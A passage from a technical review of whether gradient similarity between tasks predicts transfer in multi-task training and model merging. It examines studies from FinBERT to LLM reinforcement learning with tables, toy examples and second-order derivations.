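Noise can't explain every negative result. In *When Does Aggregating Multiple Skills with Multi-Task Learning Work?*, Ni, Jin and colleagues (2023) averaged each task's gradient over its whole training set. They trained FinBERT, a language model for financial text, on six tasks and computed the cosine between every pair of task gradients every 2,000 steps.

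Two of the tasks concerned sentiment and two concerned numbers. Gradient cosines between tasks that needed the same skill were not clearly higher than those between sentiment and number tasks. Ni and colleagues then removed one task, semantic role labelling, in which the model marks which words give a quantity, a date, a source and so on. All five remaining tasks did slightly worse without it. Their gradients did not clearly conflict more than those of the full set, though they should have if gradient similarity reflected the drop in performance.

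| Task | Trained alone | All six tasks | Without semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a headline (accuracy) | 86.6% | 87.1% | 85.9% |
| Sentiment towards a company (error) | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| Type of number (accuracy) | 87.7% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| Whether a number refers to a given stock (accuracy) | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| Cause and effect (accuracy) | 77.1% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
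| Semantic roles (F1) | 72.7% | 69.9% | – |

This is not a strong test, because there was little transfer to forecast. In the same table, removing semantic roles lowered scores on the other tasks by at most 1.3 points, while the standard deviations over five seeds were mostly between 0.4 and 1.5 points. The comparison of cosines within and between skills also came from a single training run.

Transfer was also asymmetric, as in Standley and colleagues' experiments, and Ni and colleagues note that a cosine can't capture this. Semantic role labelling appeared to help all the other tasks, but its own score was 2.8 points lower than when it was trained alone.

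### Fitting the data and generalizing from it

Even without noise, the cosine similarity between task gradients describes the training loss, whereas transfer is measured on held-out data. A partner task that makes the training data harder to fit can still improve performance on new data, as an L2 penalty often does.

A small change to the one-weight example shows how. Suppose that task A's training loss is (w − 10)², as before, but its loss on new data is (w − 8)², because the training examples are not perfectly representative. Task B's loss is w², which is the same as an L2 penalty. Joint training minimizes A's training loss plus B's loss times some weight:

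| Weight on B | Final w | A's training loss | A's loss on new data | Cosine at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 10 | 0 | 4 | undefined |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 9 | −1 |

B removes all of A's loss on new data when its weight is 0.25, but more than doubles that loss when its weight is 1. In both cases the training gradients are exactly opposed at the end, so their cosine doesn't show whether B helped. The gradient of A's loss on new data would be more informative. At w = 9, for example, it has the same sign as B's gradient, while the gradient of A's training loss has the opposite sign.

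Jiang and colleagues tried something similar in a real network, repeating their one-step experiment with an L2 penalty in place of the auxiliary task. The cosine was again a poor guide to the change in validation accuracy. They suggest that a conflicting task can reduce overfitting in the same way as a penalty. Royer and colleagues found a related pattern with two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Training on both often improved accuracy on test images but not on training images. They compare the second dataset to data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied and also makes them harder to fit.

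A simple penalty can't be the whole explanation, though. In the example, a network that starts at w = 0 and trains on A alone passes through w = 8 on its way to 10, so stopping it there would help as much as adding B. If joint training worked only as a penalty, a joint network and a separate network would be equally accurate on new data whenever their training losses were equal.

Mueller and colleagues tested this and report the comparison for five of the six groups of tasks they describe: the FashionMNIST halves, CIFAR-100, CelebA, Cityscapes and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. After each pass through the data, they computed a task's full training loss and its test performance, and they plotted one against the other instead of both against time. The joint networks generally ended with higher training losses than the separate ones. But for tasks with substantial transfer, the curves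 separated long before training ended. At the same training loss, the joint network was already better or worse on test data than the separate one.

On FashionMNIST, this gap appeared while the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value. In some of the other groups, it appeared while the loss was still more than a million times its final value. The gap then often lasted for the rest of training.

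Transfer therefore seems to depend more on which solution the network moves towards than on how closely it ends up fitting the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient conflict does harm by stopping training too soon. Gradients early in training may still carry useful information about transfer. If so, averaging the cosine over a whole run, or measuring it near the end, could hide it.

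Mueller and colleagues again used sharpness, gradient covariance and Fisher information to look for a property of training that might explain the gap. None of these measures separated helpful from harmful partners. The table lists the CIFAR-100 tasks whose accuracy changed most clearly with joint training on all 20 tasks.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in sharpness |
|---|---|---|
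| Fruit and vegetables | −8.81 | +0.17 |
| Outdoor scenes | −5.11 | +0.13 |
| Large carnivores | −3.39 | +0.04 |
| Medium mammals | −2.89 | +0.05 |
| Fish | +3.49 | +0.05 |
| Invertebrates | +3.53 | +0.07 |
| Large herbivores | +3.92 | +0.05 |

Joint training made the loss surface sharper for all seven tasks, including the three that benefited from it. On FashionMNIST, training with either the helpful partner task or the one with scrambled labels left these properties about the same or improved them.

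The same was true of methods that edit gradients. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad clearly changed the accuracy of four tasks. All four ended with higher training loss, lower sharpness and lower Fisher information than under plain summed training, whether their accuracy had risen or fallen. Higher final training loss therefore did not reliably go with better accuracy, which weakens Kurin and colleagues' suggestion that PCGrad helps by acting as a form of early stopping.

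### What else changes transfer

As an alternative to conflict, Jiang and colleagues propose that a partner does harm when it makes the combined training data less like the target's test data. They measured this similarity by the network's average confidence in its top answer on the target's test images, assuming that a network is less confident about unfamiliar data.

As the weight on the other DomainNet styles increased, confidence on Painting first rose and then fell, and the effect on Painting accuracy went from positive to negative. On Quickdraw, confidence only fell, and the effect was always negative. Two target tasks are not much evidence, and the measurement requires a trained network for each weighting, so it is more useful for explaining harm than for forecasting it.

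Their training method, ForkMerge, therefore relies on validation accuracy instead. It repeatedly trains two copies of a network, one on the target task alone and one on both tasks, then averages their weights in whatever proportion gives the best validation accuracy. With several auxiliary tasks, it uses more copies. On NYUv2, ForkMerge beat separate networks by an average of 4.03 percent. The number of steps between merges affected the results, and Jiang and colleagues argue that very short intervals can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Any forecast based on a single gradient has the same problem.

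In Kang's experiments, the amount of data from the partner made a large difference. Kang kept the hardness data fixed and trained with different numbers of resistivity samples:

| Resistivity samples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 52,388 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for hardness | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.756 | 0.668 |

Networks trained on hardness alone reached 0.832 in one experiment and 0.868 in another. Joint training therefore did little or no harm with up to 10,000 resistivity samples, but a great deal of harm with the full set. The tasks were the same throughout, so a single judgement that resistivity and hardness are compatible or incompatible would be wrong for part of this range.

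The harm to resistivity also depended on the set-up. In different experiments, joint networks for the same three properties reached an R² for resistivity of 0.842, 0.874 and 0.897, the last of which equals the result of training on resistivity alone. One difference was that the first network multiplied the losses of the two small tasks by more than 60, and the second by 10.

PCGrad raised the R² for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855, which Kang takes as confirmation that gradient conflict was harming that task. This is hard to reconcile with an average cosine of −0.0002. Strong conflicts at individual steps may have cancelled out in the average. Otherwise, PCGrad's projection could have had much effect only if one task's gradient was many times longer than the other's, and the real problem would then have been that imbalance.

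In another experiment, Kang replaced hardness with thermal conductivity, which was calculated from resistivity with a physical formula and so was as closely related to it as possible. The R² for resistivity was 0.874 with thermal conductivity, compared with 0.897 with hardness. Kang did not report the cosines, but the result fits Du and colleagues' point that a partner task can be too similar to help.

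### Why some studies find a link

The positive results on translation and toxicity come from comparing whole tasks. Wang and colleagues always gave English-to-French translation exactly one partner and averaged the cosines over training. Zhang and Cheng also compared pairs of toxicity tests. Mueller and colleagues varied both how many partners a task had and which ones, and Jiang and colleagues compared batches from the same tasks. The negative results from these last two studies concern different measures, so they do not contradict the positive ones. But their evidence that conflict can be harmless counts against treating every negative cosine as a warning.

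Wang and colleagues also computed their gradients on evaluation sentences instead of training data. This choice can matter when a network overfits, as the one-weight example shows, but it may not matter often, since Fifty and colleagues found almost the same affinities on training and validation data.

The disagreement with Ni and colleagues is more direct, because they compared whole tasks with little noise. It probably comes from the data. Wang and colleagues' partner languages ranged from Spanish to Hindi, and a coarse measure may be enough to tell a close relative of French from a distant one. The financial tasks differed less in how much they helped one another. Royer and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their count of conflicts picked out Quickdraw but was little use for finer distinctions.

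Most of Kang's alloys had a label for only one property. Zhang and Cheng would expect this to make the cosine unreliable, because the tasks share so few samples. But DomainNet's styles share no images, and Quickdraw still stood out, so gradients can be informative even without shared samples.

Studies also disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Zhang and Cheng's highest correlation, 0.94, involved the tasks' labels rather than transfer. Their correlation of 0.71 between cosine similarity and the benefit of joint training is the clearest positive result of this kind, but it leaves about half of the variance in transfer unexplained.

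## Gradient conflict when language models learn several tasks

Most of the experiments so far used small vision networks. A pretrained large language model can already handle text, mathematics and code to some degree, and learning new tasks may change its weights only slightly. But measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the older ones. Tasks whose gradients have a cosine similarity near zero can still help or harm each other, and gradient length matters as well as direction.

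Developers mainly use two methods for this further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with written answers to make those answers more probable. Its task gradient is the average gradient of the answers' log-probabilities.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning (RL) method in which the model generates a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

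### The direction that advantages cancel

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that RL tasks interfere with each other less than SFT tasks do because the advantages in each group sum to zero. They assume that the gradient s of each answer's log-probability equals m + e, where m is the same for all tasks and e is specific to the answer. The length of e is a small fraction η of the length of m.

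SFT averages these gradients, which leaves m in place. The dot product of two task gradients is then at least |m|²(1 − 2η − η²), and neither gradient is longer than |m|(1 + η), so

cosine ≥ (1 − 2η − η²) / (1 + η)²

With η = 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.65. The lower bound stays positive until η reaches about 0.41.

RL multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage A before averaging. For a group of G answers, this gives

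(1/G) Σ A(m + e) = (1/G) Σ Ae

because the advantages sum to zero. The shared direction is gone, and the size of the cosine is at most γG/(1 − γ′G). Here γ is the largest absolute cosine between the e's of two tasks, and γ′ is the largest between the e's of two answers from the same task. With G = 16, γ = 0.001 and a negligible γ′, the limit is 0.016.

For example, suppose two answers on task A have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and two answers on task B have gradients (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Averaging the gradients within each task gives (10, 0, 0) for both tasks, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the gradients are first weighted by advantages of +1 and −1, the averages are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.

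The cancellation is exact, but the assumption of a large shared direction is doubtful for RL. If a model samples answers according to its own probabilities, the average of s over those answers is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, whereas a dominant m would make that average large. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, so some common direction may remain. With ordinary sampling, though, subtracting the average reward, a standard way to reduce noise, does not change the direction of a prompt's expected gradient.

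The measurements don't fit the assumption well either. In SFT, the cosine of s between tasks was about 0.1, which would require η to be at least 0.35. In RL, it was about 0.001, whereas a dominant shared direction would put it near 1 before the advantages cancel anything.

### Why a higher cosine can mean more interference

Whatever the reason for the difference, the measurements show why the cosine alone can mislead. The effect of one task's step on another's loss depends on the dot product, which is the cosine times both lengths. Zhu and colleagues measured s on 200 samples per task and give these orders of magnitude:

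| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Length of s | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Cosine between tasks | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Implied dot product | 5 | 0.00001 |

The implied dot product is about 500,000 times as large in SFT. A factor of 100 comes from the higher cosine and a factor of about 5,000 from the longer gradients. SFT tasks can therefore have more similar gradients and still affect each other far more.

However, a positive dot product means, to first order, that the tasks help each other. Zhu and colleagues use "interference" for the dot product and bound only its size, so their theory does not explain why the effect should be harmful. Some pairs of tasks may actually conflict, since the full weight changes from SFT on mathematics and on code pointed in opposite directions. That result is hard to reconcile with a positive lower bound on the cosine.

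Curvature is another possible cause, and the damage from it grows with the square of the distance the weights move. SFT moved them by about 7.4 and RL by about 0.03, so with equal curvature the damage would be about 60,000 times as large in SFT as in RL, whatever the angle between the tasks.

### What happened to accuracy

Zhu and colleagues trained reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. They first trained the smaller model on one task at a time, using small add-on modules, and tested it on all four. SFT raised accuracy on the trained task by an average of 4.0 points and lowered it on the others by 5.1. RL raised it by 6.8 points on the trained task and by 2.3 on the others.

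They then trained all the weights and compared three ways of learning the four tasks. The figures are average changes from the starting model, in points of accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5B, SFT | 1.5B, RL | 7B, SFT | 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| One model, all tasks mixed | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| One model, one task after another | −8.3 | +10.2 | −11.7 | +7.5 |

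SFT failed badly only when the tasks were trained one after another. With mixed data, SFT stayed close to the separate SFT models, and at 7 billion weights it did better, while mixed RL did slightly worse than separate RL models. These results therefore provide no evidence that SFT tasks conflict more than RL tasks in joint training, which is where a developer would normally compare task gradients.

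In sequential training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell the most on logic puzzles, from 31 percent to 11, although logic was the last task in the sequence. SFT on logic alone had raised it to 37 percent. The earlier stages seem to have left the model unable to learn logic well, so even the failure in sequential training may not be due to later tasks erasing earlier ones.

Near-orthogonality doesn't explain the benefits of RL either. RL on mathematics raised science accuracy by 7.6 points, and RL on logic raised it by 6.1, even though the cosine between the weight changes for different RL tasks was around 0.00001, no larger than expected for two random directions in a model of this size. To first order, training on one such task should not affect performance on another.

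RL tasks can also interfere with each other. Overall, merging separately trained models reduced accuracy much less for RL than for SFT, but when Zhu and colleagues merged their RL models for mathematics and for logic games such as Sudoku, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on mathematics and 6.0 points on the games.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also casts doubt on how general the near-zero cosines are. It compares weight changes from RL on five domains and finds modest positive cosines, with the highest among mathematics, code and science. However, it counts only weights that both domains changed. Including all the weights would lower the cosine, because changes made by just one domain would add to the lengths of the vectors but not to their dot product.

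### Do tasks with larger gradients gain more?

Mixed-data RL improved both models less than sequential RL did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unequal gradient lengths may be one reason. They cite Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), who measured those lengths directly in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*.

Wu and colleagues trained three language models with GRPO on two mixtures of tasks, sampling every task equally often. The first mixture contained code, number puzzles, competition mathematics and financial questions. The second contained two sets of difficult mathematics problems and one of simple arithmetic. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient length for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics, and for arithmetic it was up to 33 times that for the difficult problem sets. The arithmetic gradient itself was therefore up to 5.7 times as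 long, which is like raising that task's learning rate by the same factor.

The model did not improve more on these tasks. Code had one of the smallest increases in training reward, and arithmetic had the smallest after the first half of training. Within a single task, however, larger gradients tended to go with larger gains.

Gradient lengths are not comparable between tasks, because they depend on how sharply each task's loss curves as well as on how much loss remains. For example, the squared gradient divided by the remaining loss is always 4 for the loss (w − 10)² and always 36 for 9(w − 10)². Each task's gradient shrinks as its loss falls, but with the same loss remaining, the second task's gradient is three times as long.

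As a further test, Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with longer gradients more often. If long gradients marked tasks with more to gain, average accuracy on test problems should have risen. It fell in five of six comparisons:

| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient length | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
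| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Several differences are small, and Wu and colleagues don't conclude that this sampling is always worse. But the results show that gradient length is a poor guide to where extra training will help. Wu and colleagues did not measure cosines between tasks, so the results give no evidence about gradient direction.

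Noise makes a gradient from a small batch look longer than it really is. An ordinary cosine divides by these inflated lengths, so noise pulls it towards zero. Wu and colleagues avoided the inflation in their length measurements by splitting each batch in half and taking the dot product of the two halves' gradients, in which independent noise averages out.

Sampling noise can make two tasks' gradients look much less similar than they are, even with a few hundred examples. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), gradients from 200 examples of a task had an average cosine of 0.847 with gradients from 1,000 examples of the same task. If each task's measured gradient had a cosine of 0.847 with its true gradient, and the noise was independent between tasks, a true cosine of 0.5 between the tasks would be measured as about 0.36. RL gradients from a handful of prompts are probably much noisier.

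### Mixtures of domains

The best recent support for the conflict view comes from Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with RL on an equal mixture of mathematics and chat. In Llama, the gradients of the two domains often conflicted. They then applied PCGrad's projection, either to the whole gradient or separately to each module (such as one layer's attention weights), and report average scores on held-out benchmarks:

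| Model | Plain mixing | Projection of the whole gradient | Projection by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |

These gains are substantial but uneven. On Qwen, about two thirds of the improvement from projection by module comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval. On Llama, the same method slightly lowered the average mathematics score.

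The method also gave inconsistent results in a later comparison. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following. Projecting gradients by module raised the average held-out score from 0.430 to 0.456 in a 30-billion-weight model but lowered it from 0.351 to 0.327 in an 8-billion-weight one. In the smaller model, plain mixing with a simple regularizer that penalized large changes in the model's outputs did better than projection, scoring 0.370.

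Other measurements found little overall conflict. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. During joint training, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero. But when they trained on the domains in sequence, held-out mathematics accuracy fell from 66.5 percent to 59.9 percent after the question-answering stage, and to 57.7 percent after creative writing.

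The cosine and the damage come from different training runs, so this is not a direct test of the forecast. Ding and colleagues do show why the damage need not appear in the cosine. If later training moves the weights by d, the change in task A's loss is exactly

a · d + ½|d|²κ

where a is A's gradient before the move and κ is an average of the curvature along the path. After thorough training on A, a is small, so the curvature term can dominate. They measured the curvature of the mathematics loss along part of the question-answering update, selected for likely interference, and found it 4 to 7 times as high as along comparable random directions.

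A cosine near zero for the whole model can also hide strong agreement in some parts of the model and strong conflict in others. Ding and colleagues found both when they compared gradients module by module. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) describes a similar pattern between prompts in five-domain RL, where positive and negative interactions nearly cancelled out. High cosines can hide disagreement too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) finds fairly high positive cosines between gradients from different wordings of the same task, although many individual entries have opposite signs. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.96 but disagree in sign in two of their three entries. The measurements cited from the two 2026 papers describe gradients, not held-out performance.

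Lin and colleagues tested whether examining each module separately improves the prediction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one step on mathematics and one on chat, and repeated this 32 times from the same starting weights with different prompts. They measured how much the chat step lowered the probability of the model's own answers to other mathematics problems.

Stronger conflict was not associated with more damage. The rank correlation was −0.19 for the whole gradient and −0.22 for conflict summed by module, and neither was clearly different from zero. A measure of how far the chat step reversed the mathematics step's changes to output probabilities had a higher correlation with damage, 0.40, but it is available only after both steps.

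Like Jiang and colleagues' one-step experiment, this test varied only the batches, not the tasks, so it can't show whether average cosines identify good partner domains. Each gradient came from two prompts with four answers each and covered only the last layer and the output weights. The answers used to measure damage could also be wrong, so making them less probable might be an improvement.

The order of training can strongly affect the result, but the cosine between two tasks' gradients at the starting weights is the same for either order, so a single cosine cannot capture this effect. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports asymmetric, order-dependent effects on test accuracy when a 4-billion-parameter model learns two reasoning domains. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama's average chat score was 31.0 when it was trained on chat after mathematics and −0.1 when it was trained on chat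 first.

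## The case that merging inherits the logic of joint training

In joint training, the argument for gradient similarity relies on a step that moves the shared weights along several task gradients at once. Merging has no such step, because a separate copy of the base model is fine-tuned for each task. The best reason to apply the same argument to merging is that the two procedures are identical for the first step of fine-tuning. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* proves this and works out how they differ afterwards.

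### Task arithmetic as a joint training step

Take a base model with weights w, and let a and b be the gradients of tasks A and B there. Fine-tune one copy on each task with a single gradient descent step of size t, computing each gradient on the task's whole training set. The task vectors are then −t·a and −t·b, and task arithmetic with scaling coefficient λ gives

w + λ(−t·a − t·b) = w − λt·(a + b)

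One joint training step of size λt on the sum of the two losses gives exactly the same weights. This holds for any number of tasks, with λ acting as part of the learning rate.

Merging therefore has the same first-order effects as joint training, and a negative dot product between two tasks' gradients slows progress on each task just as much. If gradient similarity predicts which tasks train well together, it should also predict which fine-tuned copies merge well, as long as the copies have barely moved from their starting weights.

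But the equality holds whatever the angle between a and b, so merging reproduces the joint step exactly even when the gradients are opposed. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect similarity to predict the success of merging better than it predicts the success of joint training, and its predictive value for joint training was limited in experiments.

From the second step on, the procedures differ, because each copy computes its next gradient at its own weights and the joint network computes both at the shared weights. For two tasks and λ = ½, the merged weights minus the joint weights after two steps are

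¼t²(H_A − H_B)(a − b) + terms of order t³

Here H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. (The main statement of the theorem lacks a factor of −λ that appears at the end of its proof. The formula above includes it.)

The formula contains a − b, whose length is the gradient distance, but not the gradient cosine. Gradient disagreement matters only when the two losses also differ in curvature. If their curvature is the same, averaging the copies matches joint training to this order even when the gradients are opposed.

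With λ = 1, the second-order term becomes −t²(H_A b + H_B a), which no longer vanishes when the gradients agree. In the one-weight example with losses (w − 10)² and w², the gradients at w = −20 have a cosine of 1. After two steps of size 0.1 on each copy, averaging gives w = −11, the same as joint training. Adding the full task vectors gives w = −2, while joint training on the summed loss reaches only −4. The gap arises because joint training takes smaller steps as the combined progress makes the slopes gentler, while each copy slows only with its own progress.

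A second-order difference is also not necessarily small in a normal training run. After k steps, it contains about k²/2 second-order terms, each proportional to the square of the step size t. Its size therefore depends on how far fine-tuning goes overall, and halving the step size while doubling the number of steps leaves it about the same.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* also gives an upper bound on the second-order term for simple feed-forward networks. The bound depends on the number of tasks and steps, the largest curvature and the longest gradient, but not on the angles between gradients. Crisostomi restates it with a factor that is zero for plain averaging. This can't be right when the curvatures differ, because averaging would then always match joint training to second order, which the two-task formula rules out.

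### How far the equivalence holds in practice

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* reports that, on seven image classification tasks, merging model copies fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the training data) gave about the same accuracy as merging copies trained to convergence. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, although its lead was smaller on some datasets. Gradients from the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. If most of a task vector points along the first gradient, the theorem may still be roughly accurate after the first step.

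Crisostomi describes what seems to be the same cosine measurement differently, as a comparison between the first epoch's gradient and the sum of all gradients so far. The cosine is above 0.8 after two epochs and stays above 0.6 through the tenth. This is weaker evidence because the sum includes the first gradient. If the second epoch's gradient were at right angles to the first and three quarters as long, the cosine would still be 0.8.

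The theorem also uses "epoch" for a single step on the whole training set. An ordinary epoch on 50,000 images in batches of 128 has about 390 steps. The exact equality covers only the first step, and only if both procedures use the same batches. Crisostomi lists mini-batches, momentum and Adam as open problems for the theory.

With Adam, the equality fails at the first step, because that step moves every weight by about the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient is 3 for task A and −1 for task B. The two copies move that weight equally far in opposite directions, so merging cancels the changes. Joint training would use the summed gradient, 2, and move the weight in the direction that reduces task A's loss.

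The comparison between one-epoch and converged copies doesn't test the equivalence either, since neither merged model was compared with a jointly trained one. Copies that have moved less may merge well just because they have stayed in a region where the losses change little. Yadav and colleagues did include joint training in their comparison, and found it far more accurate than task arithmetic.

Better support comes from an experiment on repeated merging that *On Task Vectors and Gradients* cites. The researchers briefly fine-tuned copies of a model, merged them, and repeated the process from the merged model. With the total amount of fine-tuning fixed, merging more often gave better results. The theory predicts that frequent merging approaches joint training, because merging after every full-batch step is joint gradient descent.

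*Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tao, Mason and colleagues, 2024) also connects merging to joint training, by way of federated learning. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies and sends the result back. The paper shows that task arithmetic is equivalent to one round of Federated Averaging, the standard algorithm. Ordinary merging therefore lacks the repeated corrections that keep federated learning close to joint training.

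Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, compared merging with joint training after four epochs of mini-batch training. Their base model has 421 million weights and answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They trained four specialists on the same 2,818 general examples, adding a different kind of example for each, such as texts containing misleading instructions or long stretches of filler. They then measured how much of each specialist's gain over a plain fine-tune survived on new test items:

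| Model | Share of the specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|
| Average of the four specialists | 52% |
| Plain fine-tune plus each specialist's full difference from it | 42% |
| Joint training, first run | 120% |
| Joint training, second run | 116% |

Joint training did far better than averaging, so four epochs seem to be well beyond the range where the two are nearly the same. However, the joint networks may also have trained more on the added examples. For three of the specialists, these examples made up about a fifth of the training data, or about 5 percent of the data averaged over all four. If joint training used every distinct example once per epoch, the same examples made up about 14 percent of its data.

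Khan and colleagues also report an average cosine of 0.45 between the specialists' changes. This is weak evidence about the skills, because they measured each change from the same plain fine-tune. Subtracting one shared network from several others gives a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the networks differ only by random noise of equal size. The specialists' changes were about as large as the difference between two plain fine-tunes with different random seeds.

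### The same gradient similarity with opposite outcomes

An example with two weights, x and y, shows how merging can succeed or fail with exactly the same gradients at the base model. Let the two losses be

L1 = ½(x − 1)² + ½ky²

L2 = ½(y − 1)² + ½kx²

and let the base model be at (0, 0). Task 1 needs x to be 1, and task 2 needs y to be 1. The constant k sets how much each task suffers when the other task's weight moves away from zero.

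At the base model, the task gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for every k. Their cosine and dot product are 0, and their distance is 1.41. Fine-tuning to convergence with small steps takes the first copy to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1), so the task vectors don't depend on k either. Adding both task vectors in full to the base model gives (1, 1), where L1 and L2 both equal k/2.

| Model | Loss on each task, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
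|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both task vectors in full (λ = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average of the two copies (λ = ½) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Joint training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With k = 0, adding the task vectors solves both tasks perfectly. With k = 4, adding them makes both losses four times as large as the base model's, and even averaging them does worse than the base model. The gradients at the base model are identical in both cases, so no measure of their similarity can distinguish the two, and neither can the cosine between the task vectors.

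The second-order formula does distinguish them. After two steps of size t, the average of the copies differs from the joint model by ¼t²(k − 1) in each weight. The average is behind the joint model when k is 0, level with it when k is 1, and ahead of it when k is 4. The same pattern holds at the end of training, when the average is at (0.5, 0.5) and the joint model is at (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.2, 0.2) for k = 0, 1 and 4 respectively.

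Joint training also does worse as k rises, so gradient similarity at the base model misses a difference in compatibility that affects joint training as well as merging. The difference shows up if the gradients are measured later. At (0.1, 0.1), which joint training passes through early on, curvature has made the gradients conflict, and the cosine is 0 for k = 0, −0.22 for k = 1 and −0.74 for k = 4. In this example, a short joint training run would therefore predict the success of merging much better than the base model's gradients alone.

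Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, gives the general form of this example. Suppose that model A has reached a minimum of its own loss, and write τ_B for task B's vector. Adding τ_B to model A in full raises A's loss by about

½ τ_Bᵀ H_A τ_B

which measures how sharply A's loss curves along the direction in which task B moved the weights. There is no first-order term, because A's gradient is zero at its own minimum. In the example, the formula gives k/2. The angle between the two task vectors does not appear in it.

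The angle can matter in other merges. Averaging halves A's task vector, and the damage to A then depends on the curvature along τ_B − τ_A. With three or more tasks, the other tasks' vectors can reinforce or cancel each other even at λ = 1. But how much each direction matters still depends on the curvature. Moayedikia also tested the full expression on a transformer with three random seeds. It correlated with the damage from merging, but no more strongly than the distance the weights had moved, so it has not yet been shown to be a better predictor in practice.

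The same approximation also gives a formula for the jointly trained model. If each loss is roughly a bowl around its own fine-tuned model, with weights w_A and w_B, the sum of the losses is lowest at

(H_A + H_B)⁻¹(H_A w_A + H_B w_B)

This is an average that gives each model more weight in directions where its loss curves more sharply. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) derives a result of this kind and treats merging as the special case in which the curvatures are equal. In the example, the curvatures are equal and averaging matches joint training only when k = 1.

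*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) identifies when merging can safely ignore curvature. Plain merging is close to the best possible merge if the tasks have the same curvature, if their task vectors are identical, or if differences in curvature are unrelated to differences between the task vectors. The second condition gives the best theoretical argument for similarity as a predictor, because two tasks that move the weights in nearly the same way can be merged safely whatever their curvature. When task vectors are close to orthogonal, however, similarity doesn't determine whether plain merging is safe, as the example shows.

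*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* takes advantage of disagreement by training separate copies on groups of datasets whose gradient directions often conflict, then averaging the copies. On a bowl-shaped loss, the averaged model always has a lower overall loss than the copies have on average, and the gain is larger when the copies have spread further apart in directions of high curvature. But the averaged model can still be worse than the base model. In the two-weight example with k = 4, the mean loss over both tasks is 1.25 for each copy, 0.625 for the averaged model and 0.5 for the base model.

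### Gradient mismatch

Instead of following training step by step, one can compare where merging and joint training end. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derive an exact formula for the difference. They assume that fine-tuning includes a penalty on moving away from the base model. In the simplest version, model A minimizes

A(w) + ½|w − base|²

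At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. Writing ∇A(w_A) for the gradient of A's loss at model A, this means

w_A − base = −∇A(w_A)

The same holds for model B. The target is a joint model w_J that minimizes αA(w) + βB(w) plus the same penalty, so

w_J − base = −α∇A(w_J) − β∇B(w_J)

Task arithmetic with coefficients α and β gives the merged model base + α(w_A − base) + β(w_B − base). Subtracting it from the joint model gives

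w_J − w_merged = −α[∇A(w_J) − ∇A(w_A)] − β[∇B(w_J) − ∇B(w_B)]

Each bracket is a gradient mismatch. The merged model's error (its difference from the joint model) is the negative of the weighted sum of these mismatches.

Unlike gradient conflict, each mismatch involves only one task's loss, at two sets of weights. Two tasks with orthogonal gradients at the base model can therefore have no mismatch or a large one.

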